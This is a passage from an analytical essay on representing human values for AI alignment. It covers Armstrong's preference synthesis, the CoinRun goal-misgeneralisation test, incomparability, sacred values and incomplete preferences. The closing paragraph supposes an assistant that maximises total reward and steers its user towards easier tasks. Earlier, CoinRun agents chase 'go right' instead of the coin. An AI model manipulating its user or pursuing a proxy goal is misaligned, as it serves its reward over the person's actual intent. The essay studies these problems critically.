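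Armstrong's later work also uses several candidates. He told AXRP that unlabelled data from a new environment can show which features no longer occur together. For example, a classifier might learn from pictures of a 0 above a 0 and a 1 above a 1, where every curve and stroke predicts the label. Once it is given a picture of a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between the upper digit and the lower one.

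*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then placed the coin at random in 50,000 new levels and measured how often different agents reached it.

| Agent | Reached the coin (per cent) |
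|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50 |
| Standard training | 59.13 |
| Maximises the average of both candidate goals | 65.42 |
| Pursues the goal a person picked | 71.70 |

The standard agent mostly got the coin by accident. In one level it went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The new method recorded the first 50 steps in each of 50 new levels, without any rewards, and used them to produce the two candidate goals. A person then looked at one picture for each goal and chose the correct goal. The adviser could similarly show Mira a silent houseboat that rocks and a flat with faint traffic noise, and ask which is closer to what she meant by quiet.

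The result is promising, but Armstrong and colleagues overstate it when they call the challenge solved. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Part of its gain may come from familiarity, because it had extra training in the new levels and they report no comparison with an agent that had the same training but pursued the old goal. The algorithm is proprietary, and the company that owns it ran the test. Separating a coin from a wall is also much easier than separating the connotations of "natural".

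Wojtowicz and colleagues left this question open, and it also applies to the more recent methods for extracting dimensions of preference. The preference about sustainability that Movva and colleagues measured probably depended on the topic, which is a reason for caution even within a single dataset.

### Whether a rough synthesis is safe enough

Armstrong expects that any real system could compute his synthesis only very badly, but he argues that even a poor approximation would rule out most disasters. For example, an AI might consider ending all meaningful human contact, because contact sometimes causes pain and people prefer to avoid pain. Armstrong reasons that if anyone can see that most people's preferences don't favour total loneliness, a very intelligent AI can see it too and would reject the plan. He adds that the synthesis would include broad preferences, such as one against killing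 everybody, and that these would push it away from terrible combinations of narrower ones.

A reader pointed out that if a separate procedure produces the utility function and the AI then maximises it, the AI's intelligence can't correct a mistake in the function. Armstrong answered that he had in mind an AI that itself approximates the ideal synthesis. The reader then asked how to give an AI that goal, and how to be confident that the ideal synthesis captures what people care about. Armstrong pointed to the definitions in his agenda and said both questions needed more research.

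The reader's objection is decisive for a system with a fixed utility function. Mira's agent could know that she hates damp and still choose the dampest flat, because it scores flats only on commute and quiet. Armstrong's argument works better for a system that aims at the ideal synthesis and is still uncertain what that synthesis contains.

Approximate weights are also less dangerous than missing dimensions, as the damp flat showed, but only if they aren't too far off. With a tenth of the proper weight on dryness, the agent would choose a flat with a dryness of 0.06, and Mira's utility would be 5.13, only slightly higher than if the agent had ignored damp. Universal loneliness is also an extreme situation, so the agenda's rule of giving less weight to preferences about such situations could weaken the preferences that should prevent it. Armstrong suggests a slight penalty for situations that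 are both extreme and ambiguous, but other considerations can outweigh that penalty.

The broad preferences also depend on concepts. A preference against killing everybody is only as reliable as the system's concept of death, and medicine has already changed the human concept once. Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that extending human values to new situations must succeed or must fail, and that he considers it mostly a question for experiments. His position is easier to defend than the agenda's claim about rough approximations, which so far rests on imagined disasters that anyone would recognise from a one-sentence description.

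## Values that resist a common scale

Most of the methods described so far assume that a person will accept less on one dimension if she gets enough on another, as Mira does with rent and commuting time. But she sometimes has no preference between two options she knows well, and she refuses to exchange some things for any amount of money. A utility function can't represent a missing preference, and it treats a refusal to trade as a very high price.

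### A small improvement that settles nothing

Mira compares the houseboat with flat 1. She likes the idea of living on the river and she likes the flat, and after a week of thinking she prefers neither. Then the owner takes 10 euros off the houseboat's rent. Mira prefers the houseboat at the lower rent, but she still doesn't prefer it to the flat. If the two homes had been equally good, any improvement to the houseboat would have put it ahead, so the adviser would be wrong to record a tie. The houseboat's utility can't be higher than, lower than or equal to the flat's.

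Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to argue that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better. Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) applies it to careers in law and philosophy, neither of which seems better. If the two were equally good, adding 1,000 dollars to the lawyer's salary would make law the better career. It doesn't, so they weren't equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, later Keeney's co-author.

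*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls such a pair a preferential gap. Gaps are hard to see in records of choices. If Mira picked the boat half the time, a Bradley–Terry model would give the two homes equal utilities. If the 10 euros added 0.05 to the boat's utility, the probability of her picking it would rise from 50 to about 51 per cent, and it would take thousands of choices to distinguish that from no change. A better test is to offer her larger discounts. If she still doesn't favour the boat at 100 euros off, a tie with some random noise becomes a poor explanation.

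*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites the same work as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

### Four explanations

Philosophers disagree about why the small improvement fails to settle the comparison. They mostly discuss which option is better, rather than which one somebody prefers.

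| Explanation | Is one option better, or are they equal? |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One of these is true, but we don't know which |
| Incomparability (Joseph Raz) | None of these is true, and the options can't be compared |
| Parity (Ruth Chang) | None of these is true, but the options are comparable in a fourth way |
| Vagueness (John Broome) | It is indeterminate which of these is true |

When someone can't rank two careers, ignorance is a natural explanation, because nobody can foresee how a career will turn out. Chang responds with an example in which it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. You have tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. Jeff McMahan suggested to her that your memory of the coffee might fade while you drink the tea, so she also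 gives an example with two dresses hanging side by side.

Chang grants that a sceptic could accept these cases and still say that in the cases philosophers care about, such as which career is better, we just don't know the answer. But Mira's preferences are more like the coffee and tea case than the career case, because the question is what she wants. She can still be wrong about that, as she was about commuting, so the adviser should rule out missing information before recording a gap.

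In 1986, Raz discussed a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang objects that this conclusion assumes "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways for two things to compare. She imagines a series of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly less creative in one respect than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that one small difference can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

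Arguments from many small steps are risky. Similar reasoning would show that a man with no hair isn't bald, since removing one hair never makes a man bald. Chang recognises this and argues separately that her cases are not of this kind. Broome thinks vagueness is the whole explanation. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he treats a vague word as a set of exact meanings, or sharpenings. For Mira, each sharpening of "better" might be an exact exchange rate between life on the river and the comforts of a flat. The boat is definitely better only if it is better on every sharpening.

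Broome once relied on the collapsing principle. Suppose it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X. The principle says that Y is then definitely better than X. If this were always true, there could be no pair of which "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all definitely false. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays and has no other preference about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland, so the principle makes France definitely better. That requires France to be definitely large, but comparing France with China in the same way requires it to be definitely not large.

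Broome's remaining formal argument is that comparisons change gradually. If the rent of the boat falls slowly from 1,500 euros to 300, the boat seems to compare steadily better with the flat. Vagueness explains this, because more and more sharpenings favour the boat. If it were simply false over some range of rents that either home was better, the comparison would seem not to change within that range. He calls this evidence inconclusive. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on his case and describes a formal model that allows for both incommensurability and vagueness.

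I don't think the adviser has to settle this dispute. Under every explanation except ignorance, a single utility function implies more than Mira's preferences support. But the adviser does need to find out whether more information would give her a preference, to decide whether to keep asking questions.

### Putting one dimension first

Refusing to trade one dimension for another is different from having no preference. Suppose Mira always chooses the quieter flat and considers rent only when two flats are equally quiet. This is a lexical ordering, which works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. It still ranks every pair of flats.

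If quiet scores are whole numbers and no rent reaches 10,000 euros, the utility function 10,000 × quiet − rent represents her preferences, because one point of quiet outweighs any difference in rent. But if quiet can take any value between 0 and 10, no utility function can represent them, as Gérard Debreu proved in 1954.

1. Suppose a utility function exists. For each level of quiet, take one flat at 900 euros and one at 1,200. The cheaper flat has the higher utility, so there is an interval between their two utilities.
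2. At a higher level of quiet, even the expensive flat beats both of the less quiet ones. The intervals for different levels of quiet therefore never overlap.
3. Each interval contains a fraction, so each level of quiet has a fraction of its own.
4. This is impossible, because all the fractions can go in one numbered list and all the levels between 0 and 10 can't.

The theorem does not contradict the earlier result that numbers can represent complete and transitive preferences over a list of flats, because that result applies to options that can be put in a list, and the points on a continuum cannot be listed.

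If the adviser can measure quiet precisely, no two flats would ever tie on it, so under a strict lexical preference rent would never matter. Mira would pay 1,300 euros instead of 800 to avoid a difference she couldn't hear. When people say that something comes first, they more often seem to mean that they need enough of it. The adviser could record that Mira won't accept a quiet score below 6 and use exchange rates above that level.

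### Values people refuse to price

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies values that people treat as sacred. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues quote a definition of a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely significant and refuses to compare or trade with ordinary values. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five studies, two of which put a price on such values. Participants responded with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", efforts to reaffirm their own commitment.

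The Prindle Institute's *The Politics of Imponderables* describes a well-known example in which a hospital administrator must choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. People condemn an administrator who chooses the money, but they are also willing to punish one who chooses the boy after thinking about it too long.

The definition combines infinite significance with a ban on comparison, and the two have different consequences for a utility function. If the boy's life had infinite significance, it would have lexical priority over money, and the comparison would be easy. If comparison is ruled out, it is wrong to compare the two at all. The anger at the slow administrator fits the ban on comparison better, though people may also take his hesitation as a sign that he nearly chose the money.

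Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz interprets this as a refusal to compare companionship with money. He denies that companionship is worth more, since people who choose money would then be acting against reason. In his view, having such a relationship requires believing that the two are incommensurable. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

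Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a trade-off they consider forbidden when someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice. A tragic choice sets one sacred value against another, as when the money the hospital saves could treat other children. Economists would add that scarce resources make such trade-offs unavoidable.

These findings make refusals hard to include in a synthesis. Suppose Mira won't say how much money would make up for never seeing her sister. Giving contact with her sister infinite weight would commit Mira to spending everything she has on one more visit. Using an average price from other people would put a number on something she declined to price. If the adviser rewords the question until she names a sum, her answer may reflect the wording. The adviser can instead record the refusal and leave options that cut her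 off from her sister out of the automatic ranking. If every option does some damage of this kind, she has to decide herself.

### Several utility functions at once

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that incomplete preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions if the preferences meet the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, with a somewhat stronger form of continuity. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If a gamble has higher expected utility than another under some functions and lower under others, the person does not rank the two.

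Suppose Mira finds two weightings of rent, commute and quiet equally acceptable. One is the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from her swing weights, and the other is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Flat 3 costs 1,000 euros, has a 55-minute commute and scores 9 for quiet.

| | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 (900 euros) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Flat 1 with 10 euros off | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Flat 2 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
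| Flat 3 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Both weightings put flat 1 above flat 3, so she prefers flat 1 to flat 3 even though flat 3 is quieter. The weightings rank flats 1 and 2 in opposite orders, and cutting flat 1's rent by 10 euros doesn't change that. If flat 1's rent falls below 875 euros, both weightings put it above flat 2, and if it rises above 1,100, both put flat 2 first. Between those rents she has no preference between the two. The model reproduces the small-improvement argument and shows how large an improvement has to be to give her a preference.

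Two utility functions can represent the whole range of weightings between them, because if one flat is better than another under both functions, it is also better under every weighted average of them.

The minimax regret method also used a range of exchange rates, but that range represented what the adviser didn't know, and asking more questions narrowed it. Mira's range is part of what she prefers, so narrowing it would misrepresent her. The calculation also matches Broome's rule that one option is definitely better than another only if it is better on every sharpening. The same set of functions can therefore represent ignorance, vagueness or a missing preference, and whoever builds the system has to record which one it represents.

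A set of functions sometimes leaves the adviser without a recommendation. A common rule allows any option that no other option beats. This excludes flat 3 and leaves Mira to choose between flats 1 and 2.

Chance produces a stranger result, which Caspar Hare described in 2010. Suppose Mira can have one of two tickets for the same coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | Flat 1 with 10 euros off | Flat 2 with 10 euros off |
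| Ticket Y | Flat 2 | Flat 1 |

Each ticket gives an even chance of either flat, and ticket X adds a discount, so X has the higher expected utility on both weightings. Yet whichever way the coin lands, she will not prefer what X gives her to what Y would have given her. Comparing the tickets one coin result at a time therefore gives her no reason to pick X, but the theorem requires her to prefer it. I think the theorem is right, because X gives her the same chance of each flat at a lower rent.

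### Values as vectors

Another approach keeps the score on each dimension separate. In *12 Open Questions about Multidimensional Value*, Muñoz (2024) represents a thing's value as a vector, a list with one number for each dimension. Coffee might be (10, 5) and tea (5, 10). Whether coffee is better than tea then depends on the rule used to compare the vectors.

| Rule | Coffee (10, 5) and tea (5, 10) | Coffee improved to (11, 5) |
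|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers | Equal | Coffee is better |
| Compare the first number, then the second | Coffee is better | Coffee is better |
| Require at least as much on both and more on one | No ranking | No ranking |

Only the last rule, dominance, reproduces the small-improvement argument, but it leaves too many pairs unranked. Under this rule, a drink at (100, 4.9) would not beat one at (5, 5). Mira's two weightings are a compromise, because they rank more pairs than dominance does and fewer than a single sum does.

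Muñoz asks what general rules would make a comparison insensitive to small improvements. He asks whether some dimensions count for more than others, which may have no definite answer because one can rescale a dimension and adjust its weight to compensate, as with the axes learned from choices. He also asks how many dimensions there are, and whether familiar values such as knowledge and pleasure are single dimensions or collections of them.

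Two of his questions affect every method that scores dimensions separately. One is whether a thing's value on a dimension is fixed or depends on what we compare it with. If adding the houseboat to the list changed Mira's score for flat 1, the adviser could not store one vector for each home. The other is whether a thing's values on all the dimensions determine its overall value. If they don't, the adviser could score a home correctly on every dimension and still misjudge its overall value.

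He also suggests that AI systems may represent values in far more dimensions than people can follow. He asks whether an algorithm could reduce these to a few understandable dimensions and measure the error. If so, people could get imperfect but meaningful justifications for a system's decisions.

### What a utility function leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also objects that a utility function doesn't contain a person's reasons. The function records that Mira prefers flat 1 to flat 2, and perhaps by how much, but a system needs to know her reasons to predict what she would endorse in an unfamiliar case. Adding named features helps only partly, because many values are not features that a system can observe directly in an option. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, the system has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action furthers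 that goal.

The paper proposes modelling decisions in three stages.

1. **Evaluate.** Separate procedures judge the options by each value, such as helpfulness or honesty.
2. **Commensurate.** Another procedure combines these judgements into a ranking where the person is willing to combine them, and leaves gaps where she isn't. It can also record why she accepted a trade-off.
3. **Decide.** A final procedure chooses an action using the ranking, which may be incomplete.

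The paper suggests that language models could supply some of the meaning of the value words within a more structured model of the person. It presents the three stages as a framework and reports no test of whether they predict choices better than a utility function does.

A reader of Armstrong's agenda raised a related difficulty. Suppose a designer wants a robot to accept correction and can score how well a decision process does so. That score can't go directly into a utility function over states of the world, because it applies to decision processes. The designer has to convert states into decision processes and scores into utilities, and each conversion can introduce errors.

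I find the objection about reasons less damaging than the one about gaps. A system can store Mira's reasons and separate dimensions alongside a utility function, and a tree of objectives already does some of this. But a single function can't represent a missing preference, whatever notes are stored with it. The paper grants that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that people are usually willing to combine their values within a limited context. Choosing between two ordinary flats is probably such a context for Mira.

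### Stability and exploitation

Armstrong wants the synthesis to produce a utility function for the sake of stability, especially in agents that can modify themselves. He thinks human preferences will soon become fixed in any case, and would rather start from something stable than let an unstable set of preferences drift until it settles. Utility functions are also easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

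His argument that an agent without a utility function loses value is plausible for circular preferences like the stamp collector's, but the argument against incomplete preferences has to work differently. Suppose Mira has flat 1 at 900 euros.

1. Someone offers her flat 2 in exchange. She has no preference, so she may accept.
2. Then someone offers her flat 1 again, at 910 euros. She has no preference between that and flat 2 either, so she may accept again.

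She now has the flat she started with and pays 10 euros more. Neither swap went against her preferences, but they didn't require her to accept either. Johan Gustafsson gave a money-pump argument for completeness in 2022 and then used it to help derive the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports Elliott Thornley's reply that an agent can avoid the loss by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. Mira turned down flat 1 at 900 euros, so she refuses it at 910 and keeps flat 2. Sami Petersen developed this into a formal rule for choosing over time, which protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

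The rule requires Mira to remember what she turned down. Someone with the same preferences and the same flat 2, but a different history, could accept the offer she refuses. Gustafsson's argument rules this out by relying on the principle that a rational choice depends only on what is still ahead. I don't find that principle compelling enough to require Mira to invent a preference. Broome also sees nothing irrational in Mira going back to an option she rejected if she disowns her earlier choice, even if she ends up worse off.

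Even if Mira avoids certain losses, she still has some reason to adopt a single utility function. Suppose she gets two offers whose effects on her utility add together. One raises her utility by 0.03 on the first weighting and lowers it by 0.01 on the second, and the other does the reverse. She has no preference between accepting and declining either offer by itself, so she might decline both, even though accepting both would raise her utility by 0.02 on each weighting.

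An agent that considers its choices together would see this and accept both offers. If it can choose between plans at random, any plan that no other plan beats on both weightings is best on some weighted average of the two. A careful planner with incomplete preferences can therefore act as if it had one utility function. This supports Armstrong's expectation about behaviour, but a designer still can't tell which average to use, because Mira's preferences allow all of them. A designer who fixes one in advance makes a choice that Mira could have made herself.

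*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that a system with complete preferences may steer people towards particular careers or ways of life before they have formed a preference. It suggests that leaving gaps in an AI system's preferences could also make the system safer. An assistant that maximises its total reward over all the tasks it receives has a reason to persuade Mira to give it easier ones, such as searching for any flat instead of a quiet one. The paper proposes a system with complete preferences within each sequence of tasks and none between different sequences. Such a system would still try to do each task well but would have no reason to influence which tasks it gets. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build this into systems at scale.
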